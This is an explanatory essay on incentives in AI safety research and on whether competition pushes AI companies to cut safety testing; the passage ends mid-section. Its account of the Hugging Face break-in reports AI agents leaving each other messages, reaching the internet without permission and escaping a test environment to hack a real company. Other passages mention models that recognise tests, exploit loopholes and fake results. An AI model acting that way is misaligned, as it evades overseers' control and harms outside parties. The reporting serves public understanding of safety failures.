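According to *Still a drop in the bucket*, by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, about 45,000 articles on AI safety were published from 2018 to 2023, making up about 2% of all AI research in that period.

Newer figures imply that safety makes up a slightly larger share of AI research, just under 3%. For 2019 to 2024, ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, which is 21% of all safety articles, so the total is about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, or roughly a tenth of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles. ETO improved its data between the two estimates, so some of the increase may come from the change in method.

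Safety research has grown much faster at the leading conferences. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A separate count covers only ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

| Year | Safety papers at ten conferences | Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Not counted | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
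| 2024 | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| 2026 | Not counted | 8.3% (without NeurIPS) |

The conference figures are higher than ETO's, even though ETO uses a much broader definition. ETO tried to include everything commonly linked to AI safety and security, while Silva counted only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems and classed discrimination and privacy as ethics. Including ethics papers would raise the 2025 share from 6.4% to 12.4%.

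The two sources give different figures because they cover different research. ETO includes all English-language articles on AI, many of them about applications such as medicine. Its 2% is an average over years before most of the growth. Silva's average over six years is 3.1%.

Sorting papers by title and abstract also causes errors. When a second language model classified papers by whether safety or ethics was central to them, its labels matched those of Silva's model 85% of the time. Errors of that size could change the figure for any one year, but they are unlikely to have produced a thirteenfold increase.

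### Why a high citation average can mislead

Safety articles in ETO's 2018–2023 data had 28 citations on average, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. This is evidence against the idea that researchers give up citations by working on safety. It doesn't show that a new safety paper would be well cited, because a few highly cited papers can greatly raise an average.

Suppose AI safety and AI as a whole each have 100 papers, and 90 papers in each field get 10 citations each. If the other ten get 190 each in safety and 70 each in AI as a whole, the averages are 28 and 16, but the median paper gets 10 citations in both fields.

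ETO's tables suggest that safety citations are this uneven. American safety articles from 2019 to 2024 averaged 48 citations each. About 14% of them were among the most-cited tenth of safety articles worldwide, and these averaged 235. That group therefore received about two-thirds of all citations to American safety articles, and the rest averaged about 18.

Growth in a field also raises its average citations per paper. Suppose every paper cites ten papers from the previous year in its own field. If the field stays the same size, each paper gets ten citations. If the field doubles every year, each gets twenty, and the number falls back to ten when growth stops. Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS doubled from 370 in 2024 to 744 in 2025, so this effect could be large. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) reports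 that safety and robustness had the steepest growth of any AI topic in both papers and citations. Researchers who enter the field because of those citations may get fewer themselves, because growth may have slowed by the time they publish.

The average also depends on who writes the papers. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared papers from five AI companies with papers from six American universities. After they accounted for subject, a company paper's odds of being among the most-cited 1% were about 4.5 times those of a university paper. If well-known company teams write many of the safety papers, a student who switches to safety will not get the citations those teams get.

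A fairer test would compare each researcher's safety papers with their other papers from the same year. ETO's averages can't be used for this comparison.

### Which safety problems researchers choose

Three subjects account for 72% of Silva's 2,182 safety papers:

- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model (35%)
- red-teaming, or attacking a model to find ways around its safeguards (19%)
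- alignment training, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend (18%)

Few papers deal directly with the catastrophes that people in the field often warn about. Silva found 14 papers on models that deceive people or pursue hidden goals, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, two on controlling a model that may be working against its developers, and one on biological risk. Together these papers make up 1.3% of the total. In the count of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers, which used different instructions, the same four subjects make up about 4%.

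This is roughly what critics of judging researchers by how many papers they publish would expect. Researchers can study the internals of a small public model, or attack it, in a few months and score the results automatically. About 94% of the safety papers rely on automated scores, while only 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems.

But research on the subjects that look neglected may be published elsewhere. Companies often publish tests for dangerous capabilities in reports on their own models, and a lot of safety research comes out as preprints, workshop papers or blog posts. Some problems, such as deception, were also hard to study until recently because older models were not capable enough to deceive people in ways worth studying.

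Which problems count as neglected also depends on how safety is defined. Silva mainly argues that the usual definition leaves out harm to Black communities. Only eight of the safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because papers on social bias were sorted into ethics. But some of those ethics papers found that safety tools, such as filters for toxic language, work badly for speakers of African American English. A safety team that reads only safety papers could easily miss this.

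Strauss and colleagues looked for a different gap, between research done before a model's release and research on what happens afterwards. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from these institutions:

- Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI
- Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington

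Strauss and colleagues used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so if two of its four authors worked at OpenAI, the company was credited with half the paper and half its citations.

Across all subjects, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers averaged 22. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. Most of the companies' safety citations went to work on alignment and on testing models, nearly all of it before release. Research on ethics and bias was much more prominent at the universities.

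They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks in everyday use, such as misinformation, persuasion, medical settings and copyright. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, along with a focus on existential risk. Companies have a reason not to publish evidence that their products cause harm. But universities did only slightly better, even though they don't sell these products. Their main problem may be that they lack access to records of how people use a model, which belong to the company that runs it. If so, rewarding professors for such research would not help much unless companies also shared the data.

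The 4% and 6% are rough figures because a keyword search misses safety papers that use other words and picks up papers that have little to do with safety. Only 26% of the medical papers it found were safety papers.

The citation totals can also depend heavily on a single paper. One OpenAI paper, on training models to follow instructions, has about 13,000 citations but seems to be missing from the data. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by nearly three-quarters, which would strengthen the conclusion that companies dominate citations.

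### Capability work with a safety label

If safety brings credit, researchers have a reason to describe other work as safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, warned that people could present ordinary improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety. They tested whether common safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, made this easy:

1. They collected the scores of several dozen models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical knowledge.
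2. They combined these into one capability score per model, using the combination that best captured the differences between models. For chat models it captured about 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the same models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

A correlation near 100% means the most capable models also look the safest. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two benchmarks of how well models satisfy users, had correlations of 79% and 62% with capability. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A company could therefore raise its score on such benchmarks just by training a larger model.

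A benchmark with a high correlation may still be useful, because more capable models may really be better at understanding what people want. But if that improvement comes with larger models anyway, a safety team adds little by working on it. Ren and colleagues showed that relabelling was possible, but they didn't show how often researchers did it.

Later tests on newer models give less consistent results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. How closely R-Judge results tracked capability depended on how the answers were scored. Average accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with a general knowledge test, but the share of safe records correctly labelled safe had a correlation of only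 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models, so results from a few models can be very misleading.

Another weakness of R-Judge's official score is that always answering "unsafe" gets 0.69, which beats five of the 21 models that gave usable answers.

Safety benchmarks also differ in what they measure. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examined eight of them across 134 models and found that they measured three separate abilities, one of which was strictness in refusing requests. Models that did well on several tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test that penalises refusing harmless ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) covered 56 benchmarks and found that capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models in similar orders, while safety benchmarks with the same label did not. That may be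 because safety has many aspects, and it doesn't mean the benchmarks are badly made.

A method that fails on one safety benchmark may do well on another with the same label, which makes selective reporting easier. For someone who wants credit, this inconsistency may be more useful than the link between safety benchmarks and capability.

Relabelling capability work as safety work probably cannot explain most of the growth in safety papers. Alignment training is the subject closest to the benchmarks that worried Ren and colleagues. Even if all 398 of Silva's papers on it were really capability work and all appeared in 2025, the remaining safety papers would still be 4.4% of that year's total, compared with 0.5% in 2020. Some papers on other subjects may also be mislabelled, but nobody seems to have checked them one by one.

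### What employers look for

Jobs probably matter more than citations to early-career researchers. But there is much less evidence on hiring, and most of it concerns how much people publish.

Chen and colleagues report more than 4.5 papers a year per AI faculty member. They divide the number of papers by "effective" faculty, so a professor who publishes in four areas counts as a quarter of a person in each. The figure measures how much the field publishes and gives little evidence of what a new professor needs to be hired.

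Shaw, Maher and Webster (2026), in *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem*, report a common belief in software engineering, a neighbouring field, that a new PhD needs "10 good papers" to get a good academic interview and about as many for an industrial job. They describe a spiral in which applicants who think employers count papers write more of them, which raises the number everyone else needs.

The pressure to publish starts before the doctorate. *Advice to Prospective Students*, by the head of a machine learning group at the University of California, San Diego, says it is "almost a necessity" for applicants with a master's degree to have one or two papers at the conferences where the group publishes. Dettmers (2018), in a guide to doctoral applications, ranks recommendations first and research experience second, and measures that experience by publications, first authorship and the prestige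 of the conference.

University jobs have recently become scarcer. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports that departments had 6.6% fewer assistant professors in 2025 than in 2024, although they still had 20% more than in 2020. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate that 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names computing power as one reason AI researchers leave universities. Some safety experiments also need access to a frontier lab's private models, which gives safety researchers another reason to leave.

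Demand for safety researchers has grown, but from a low level. By one estimate, about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022. Organisations often have too few senior people to supervise beginners, so they prefer applicants who can already work alone. Publishing is one way for applicants to show they can work independently.

No public dataset appears to link hiring decisions to whether candidates worked on safety or how carefully they worked, so we can only infer the effects of hiring from the criteria committees use. A committee that counts papers at leading conferences gives a safety paper the same weight as any other. This would neither draw researchers towards safety nor push them away, but it would favour quick safety projects over slow ones, even if the committee cared a great deal about safety.

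### What papers tell an employer once AI can write them

Employers count papers partly because writing a good one used to require skill. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (Pal and Park, 2026) presents a model in which AI weakens that link. The model is mainly about mathematics and theoretical science, where AI can already produce strong results for people who don't fully understand them.

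Applicants have high, medium or low potential. Those with high or medium potential choose between studying their field deeply, which takes more effort, and studying it shallowly while using AI to write papers. High-potential applicants produce many papers either way, but medium-potential applicants do so only if they use AI. Low-potential applicants have no choice, and end up with few papers and little understanding.

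The employer sees how many papers an applicant has and whether she passes an interview. Applicants who understand the field always pass, and the rest fail with probability τ. Hiring an applicant is worth A to the employer if she has many papers, plus B if she understands the field. Leaving the post empty is worth r.

If A is at least as large as r, papers alone justify hiring someone. Employers then hire everyone with many papers, even people who fail the interview, and nobody studies deeply. A more accurate interview makes no difference, because failing it has no consequences.

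If A is smaller than r, several outcomes can be stable, depending on what each side expects of the other. The percentages below assume that 30% of applicants have high potential, 50% medium and 20% low, and that the interview catches 90% of those who don't understand.

| Whom employers hire | Who studies deeply | Share of those hired who understand |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with many papers (only if A is at least r) | Nobody | 0% |
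| Nobody | Nobody | No one is hired |
| People with many papers who pass | High-potential applicants | 86% |
| Anyone who passes | High- and medium-potential applicants | 98% |
| Only people with few papers who pass | Medium-potential applicants | 96% |

Out of 100 applicants, 30 have high potential, study deeply and pass. Another 50 have medium potential and use AI, and five of them pass by luck. So 35 applicants have many papers and pass, and 30 of them, or 86%, understand the field.

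For this outcome to last, employers must find such people worth hiring, which requires A + 0.86B to be at least r. If r is 1 and A is 0.5, B has to be at least 0.58. Deep study must also be worth the effort to applicants. An applicant who values the job at W will put in the extra effort δ only if τW is at least δ. If δ is a fifth of W, the interview has to catch at least a fifth of the people who don't understand.

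The outcome in which employers hire nobody sustains itself. When no one studies deeply, everyone who passes the interview was lucky, so employers learn nothing from a pass. A single applicant who studied deeply would look like the lucky ones and would not get the job. This can happen however much employers value understanding, and one department cannot fix it alone. In Pal and Park's simulations, where people copied whatever was working for others, populations often ended up with nobody studying deeply.

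In a second version of the model, AI lets high-potential applicants write twice as many papers as they could by studying deeply. Their papers alone are enough to get them hired once A reaches half of r. So as AI raises output, employers have to put less weight on each paper to keep the same incentive to learn.

Care is like understanding in this model, because employers can't see it directly and it takes time that could go into papers. If AI can produce ten plausible papers on safeguards, an employer can learn little from the number of papers about whether the applicant would notice that a safeguard doesn't work. An interviewer could ask her which checks she ran and what would have changed her mind. The model implies that such questions help only if the answers are hard to fake and she would lose the job over a bad one.

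The model leaves out people who learn by working with AI and treats understanding as something one either has or lacks. Both assumptions make the choice starker than it is. The model also uses no data, so it can't show whether employers are already in the trap.

### Credit, funding or concern about risk?

Researchers may have moved into safety because it brings credit, because someone pays for it, or because they worry about what AI could do. The number of safety papers grew fastest after 2023, when language models were already famous. All three reasons probably became stronger at about the same time, so it is hard to tell from the timing which of them drew researchers in.

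Funding from organisations devoted to AI safety cannot account for most of the recent papers, unless a lot of it goes unrecorded. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had a visible link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. Over the whole period, 120 of about 2,300 papers name the funder Open Philanthropy in their acknowledgments. These counts miss some links, and they don't include ordinary government grants, which may have paid for much of the rest.

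If credit were attracting researchers to safety, we would expect newcomers from outside the safety community. Safety papers at those three conferences increased about fifteenfold between 2022 and 2025, while the estimated number of full-time technical safety researchers only doubled. The newcomers entered a field with high average citations, at a time when ICLR was accepting papers on new topics more readily than papers on old ones. But many of them may already have been studying language models and become worried about what they saw.

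Few papers deal with deception or dangerous capabilities, but this is only weak evidence that concern about safety isn't researchers' main motive. A researcher who wants only citations might choose to work on interpretability, but so might a worried researcher, who may think it will help to detect deception later or may lack access to the models she would need for anything else.

Following individual researchers would give better evidence. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) labels each computer scientist by the subfield in which they published most each year, and records a move when the label changes. If researchers adapted this method to include a label for safety, they could see who moved into safety, when, and what happened to their citations, grants and jobs.

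| Main reason | Who would move into safety | What they would do when conditions change |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | People whose first safety papers do better than their other papers | Leave when safety papers lose their advantage |
| Funding | People who win safety grants, far more often than those who narrowly miss one | Leave when the grants end |
| Concern | People who said they were worried before they moved, even if moving costs them citations or pay | Stay |

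Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one would be especially useful, because the two groups should be about equally able and equally worried about safety. If they later publish the same amount on safety, the grants made little difference to what they studied. This comparison could still understate the effect of funding, since a large new fund can persuade people to apply who would not otherwise have considered the subject.

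Hiring needs a separate study, in which researchers could ask members of hiring committees to rate invented CVs with details varied at random. Some candidates would have published on safety and others on making models more capable. Some would have five quick papers, and others two papers and a careful replication of somebody else's safeguard. The ratings would show whether a safety record helps a candidate, and how much it hurts to publish fewer papers in order to check work carefully. Committee members might claim to value care more than they do in practice, so the researchers should also compare the ratings with the people their departments have actually hired.

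## Do AI companies cut safety work when rivals press?

Companies rarely explain why they tested a model for a week rather than a month, so the evidence on whether pressure from rivals hurries them is indirect. Some comes from a game in which researchers set the rules and recorded every choice. The rest comes from leaks, company documents and a lawsuit, which show much more about what companies did than about why they did it.

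### A race between paid players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them to play a game in which each ran a company racing the other to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew when it would stop. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two shared them if they were level. Players also earned up to 2.4 points each round, with unsafe choices earning more than safe ones.

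A winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had made that choice, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who lost the race faced no such risk. This table, calculated from the rules, shows a player's expected points in a nine-round race if each player sticks to one choice throughout.

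| Maximum risk | Both safe | Player unsafe, rival safe | Player safe, rival unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, unsafe development is the better choice, even for the two players together. At the higher risks, the two do best if both are safe, but a player whose rival is always unsafe does better by being unsafe too. Against a rival who is always safe, a player needs only one unsafe round to finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that round carries only a 10% chance of a setback.

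Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting their data, and both failed. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. They also expected people who like to gamble to choose unsafe development more often, but a separate test of risk preferences did not predict how often players chose it. They added the 10% group later.

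They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players tended to respond to a rival's unsafe choice with one of their own. If a player had just chosen safe development, a rival's unsafe choice raised the player's odds of switching to unsafe development by about 80%, enough to turn a 50% chance into about 65%. After a round in which both had chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter.

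The second result is fragile. It is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant (p = 0.11) when the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. Among players who had just taken a risk against a safe rival, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction. The evidence that players copied each other is therefore stronger than the evidence that falling behind made them reckless.

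The game cannot show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every player had a rival. Tiokhin and Derex, by contrast, had some students play alone for comparison in their experiment with coloured tiles. The rival's moves in the game were also not assigned at random, so Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating the link between one player's move and the next as cause and effect.

Applying the game's results to companies takes further assumptions. In the game, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, and the runner-up gets no prize, which is harsher than most product races. Players also had no customers, regulators or worried employees. If companies do behave like the players, their records should tend to show them taking shortcuts after their rivals do.

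### A week for GPT-4o, and days for o3

In July 2024 the Sun Journal carried a Washington Post report on how OpenAI had tested GPT-4o, a model it launched that May. Three people who knew about the matter said that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that safety staff felt pressed to meet it. The staff fitted their tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, into one week. Before the tests began, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party.

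OpenAI denied cutting corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team said a week was enough to complete the tests, even if the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed the tests and booked evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with management that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. But the advisers who were to judge the results had little time to study them, and OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

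The team rushed its testing, but nobody quoted in the report names a test that it skipped, so it isn't clear that the team cut any safety work. The immediate cause of the rush was a deadline. Competition with Google may have influenced that deadline, since OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, but the people quoted don't say so.

In April 2025, sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing and wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (Investing.com, 2025) says eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to assess new models. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the model was o3, and GPT-4 had received six months of testing. One tester called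 the change "reckless", City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports. All three articles retell the same Financial Times report, so they count as one piece of evidence.

OpenAI replied that it had automated much of the work. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could explain part of the fall in testing time from months to days. More frequent releases could too, because each model then changes less from the last. Calendar time is also a poor measure of testing, since ten people with good software may do more in a week than two people in a month.

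A more specific complaint is harder to answer by pointing to automation. OpenAI had committed to tests in which specialists first retrain a model on a subject such as biology, then find out how much it could help someone determined to misuse it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models, which is close to skipping the check. OpenAI answered that no standard requires such retraining and that it documents its methods openly. The people quoted blame competition, while OpenAI's answer implies that it thought less testing was enough. Cost could also have played a part, since these tests need special data and outside experts.

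The number of days spent on testing has become even less informative since then. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a long test can still miss a dangerous ability. They also report that several companies, while competing with each other, released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

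Companies can also cut safety work while leaving their release tests unchanged. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling far more capable AI, but people familiar with the matter told Fortune that it never delivered (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). Jan Leike, who had helped lead that research, resigned days after GPT-4o launched and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint is about the company's priorities, which could equally reflect a desire to sell products or fear of a particular rival.

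### Models released before their safety documents

AI companies usually publish a model card or system card, which describes how they tested a model and what they found. In 2025 several models came out without one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

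Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so did not need its own card. Both replies may be true. This evidence is limited because a company can finish its tests on time and write them up late. Without the document, outsiders cannot tell whether the company had finished testing.

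The delay does harm whatever its cause, because people use the model before anyone outside the company can check the tests. But we can't tell from the delay alone whether rivals caused it. Writing the document takes staff time, and a company that sees little demand for it may put it off even without pressure from rivals. Since January 2026, California law has required developers of frontier models to publish a report on each new model no later than its release, so publishing late may now be illegal.

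### Policies that allow for careless rivals

Some companies have written into their safety policies that rivals' conduct may affect their own safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, that allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce that it is relaxing its requirements, and judge that doing so will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its own framework that year that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

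Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Under the earlier version, it had committed to hold back more capable models until suitable safeguards were ready. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. This is the clearest case of a company naming its rivals as a reason for promising less. However, Anthropic may still do what it no longer promises, so the change doesn't show that its safeguards have weakened.

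The companies argue that if a rival has already released a dangerous system, one careful company can prevent little of the harm and may lose its influence over the industry. Models of the race give this some support, since one lab that slows down alone achieves much less than all of them slowing down together. But a clause that lets a company relax its safeguards in response resembles a strategy in Fernández Domingos and Han's game, in which a player starts safe and then copies the rival's last move. If every company follows it, one lapse can spread through the whole industry. A false report of a lapse can have the same effect, which is a good reason to require proof before any company relaxes a safeguard.

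Companies have also been accused of ignoring their own policies, but the best-documented dispute was not about rivals. In February 2026, critics said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework requires for models with high hacking ability (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or works against them. OpenAI replied that the requirement applies only if the model can also work independently for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. It did not defend the release by pointing to a competitor who lacked the safeguards.

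### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks largely on their own) could hack. About 700 of them escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later published a detailed account of what its staff knew at each point, *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

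| Date | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | Testing continued |
| 27 June | An alert led to agents that were probing the research network | On-call staff decided not to stop the test |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of a software store inside the network | Staff took it offline and closed the known holes by the next day |
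| 7 July | No new finding | Hacking tests resumed |
| 19–20 July | New alerts, then evidence that the agents had broken into Hugging Face | Staff stopped the tests |

The agents reached the internet again on 8 July, one day after the tests resumed. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signs. It says the leaders responsible for handling such incidents had not grasped the importance of the agents' messages when the tests resumed.

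OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure everything the models could do. This is normal in such a test and not a shortcut in itself, but it leaves safety to depend on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI had not used the monitoring system from its public products during these tests. When it later ran that system on a sample of the agents' records, it found that the system would have flagged many dangerous actions.

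OpenAI told reporters that it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads", as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The company may have thought that isolation was enough, and it says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. It may also have wanted to save computing power. Its new protections, which include much more monitoring, add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. A company short of computing power has an obvious reason to avoid that increase, whether or not it faces a rival.

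The decision to resume on 7 July looks more like haste, since staff had spent only two days on a serious compromise. But OpenAI does not explain the decision in its account of those days. Staff may have been behind schedule, or they may have believed they had fixed the problem.

In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026), Helen Toner said the companies "are moving so fast that they are not taking the time". Toner knows OpenAI well but left its board in 2023, so this is an informed opinion about the industry, not a firsthand account of the tests.

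California made a similar charge when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack followed from a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and kept testing after it had evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The state still has to prove these claims. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major lab has identified.

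The outside review does not settle the question. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI studying the actions of the agents, not the managers. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, so the review did not cover the decision of 27 June.

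Other companies made comparable mistakes. Anthropic and Meta found that their models had broken into real companies during tests, after a contractor, Irregular, wrongly gave the models internet access. Anthropic's staff also failed to notice at first. An honest configuration error is not corner-cutting and can happen without a race. Still, if every company is hurrying, we would expect careless monitoring at all of them, so the similar failures don't rule out competition as a cause.

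### When companies did stop

After the break-in, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, the first time it had paused development over safety. It kept its largest planned training runs on hold for longer. It also rated an unreleased model, Astra, a "Critical" hacking risk and delayed its release. OpenAI's framework commits it to halting development at this level until it has worked out adequate safeguards. OpenAI has since released models under the Astra name.

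The pause counts against the view that no company can slow down while others race. OpenAI gave up time and computing power, even though its framework was vague enough that it could have argued Astra fell below the threshold. But the pause came after a public scandal, when several state attorneys general were already asking questions and continuing as before would also have hurt the company. It shows what a company will do under public scrutiny, while most decisions about testing are made in private.

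Some of the new rules would matter even out of public view. Staff must now stop the test if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. On 27 June the default was to continue, and the test went on because nobody saw a need to stop it.

Anthropic stopped testing its models' hacking skills after its own incidents. This prevented further break-ins, but Anthropic also learned less about what the models could do. If safety work were measured by the number of completed tests, the decision would count as a cut, although the motive was caution.

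### What companies publish and what they hold back

Publication decisions are a way to compare how strongly credit and commercial interests influence a company. A company that delays a paper risks losing priority, and its researchers lose some of the credit. If it delays the paper anyway to protect a product, it is putting its commercial interests ahead of credit.

Google DeepMind seems to have made that choice. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had imposed a six-month delay on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made researchers seek more approvals. A delay that long loses researchers a lot of credit, given how many citations late papers lost in Hill and Stein's protein races and how quickly AI research goes out of date. A person close to DeepMind told the newspaper that the company still published hundreds of papers a year. OpenAI had gone further in 2023,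 when it left the size, data and training method of GPT-4 out of its technical report, citing both competition and safety.

The restrictions fall mainly on methods that would help a competitor, so they are stronger evidence about research on making models more capable than about safety research. Most safety papers reveal less that a rival could use, so companies have less reason to restrict them. A paper that exposes a weakness in the company's own product is an exception, because it can harm sales without helping a rival build a better model.

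Seeking credit does not always conflict with commercial interests. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the method behind its R1 model in January 2025 and let anyone download the model. OpenAI earned credit for its 722 mathematics manuscripts but did not disclose how it had built the system that wrote them. Companies publish readily when a result advertises a product without revealing how the product works.

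Companies gain little prestige from reporting safety incidents and take on some legal risk. OpenAI published 37 pages on the break-in and gave outside reviewers about 1,300 records of its agents' actions and reasoning. Yet according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but disclosed only 27 cases publicly. If the numbers are right, other labs had no chance to learn from most of what OpenAI knew about these failures. OpenAI says it has been transparent and has published detailed reports.

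### Records that could settle the question

Each company would need to keep the same few records for every release:

- the tests it planned, fixed before testing began, and the ones it completed
- the hours of work and computing power that each test used
- the planned launch date and every change to it
- who approved an exception, and the reason they gave at the time
- the dates on which staff learned of a rival's plans

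Researchers could then compare releases that came soon after a rival's surprise launch with releases that didn't. If companies dropped a planned test in 40% of the first group and 20% of the second, researchers would need about 80 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Five companies that each released eight models a year would take at least four years to produce those 160 releases, so one company's records would not be enough.

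The records would also help to separate the possible causes of cuts in testing. If deadlines are the cause, companies should test less before fixed events such as conferences, whatever rivals do. If cost is the cause, they should drop the most expensive tests first, even when neither deadlines nor rivals are pressing. If staff believe that less testing is enough, they should drop tests that have repeatedly found no problems. Outsiders could check that belief by running the dropped tests.

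METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and employs two of the three reviewers of the break-in, has collected 44 cases in which agents escaped from tests, faked results or acted against their users' wishes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track such cases and let independent experts lead or review investigations of the worst. METR also asks for access to the models and their training data, which would help explain why agents misbehave. To find out whether speed was to blame, investigators would also need the staff's messages and schedules. They could ask who decided to restart the tests on 7 July, what the company would have lost by delaying another week, and whether anyone had mentioned a competitor.

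## Would changing the rewards change behaviour?

Some journals, archives and governments have changed their rules without waiting for better records. Each of the four positions suggests a different remedy, but few institutions that have tried one have measured the results.

### Giving the second team more credit

If scientists hurry because they fear being scooped, a journal can reassure them by agreeing to publish their work even when another team has just published similar results. *PLOS Biology* has done so since 2018 for papers submitted within six months of the other team's publication. Nobody seems to have measured whether its authors now take more time.

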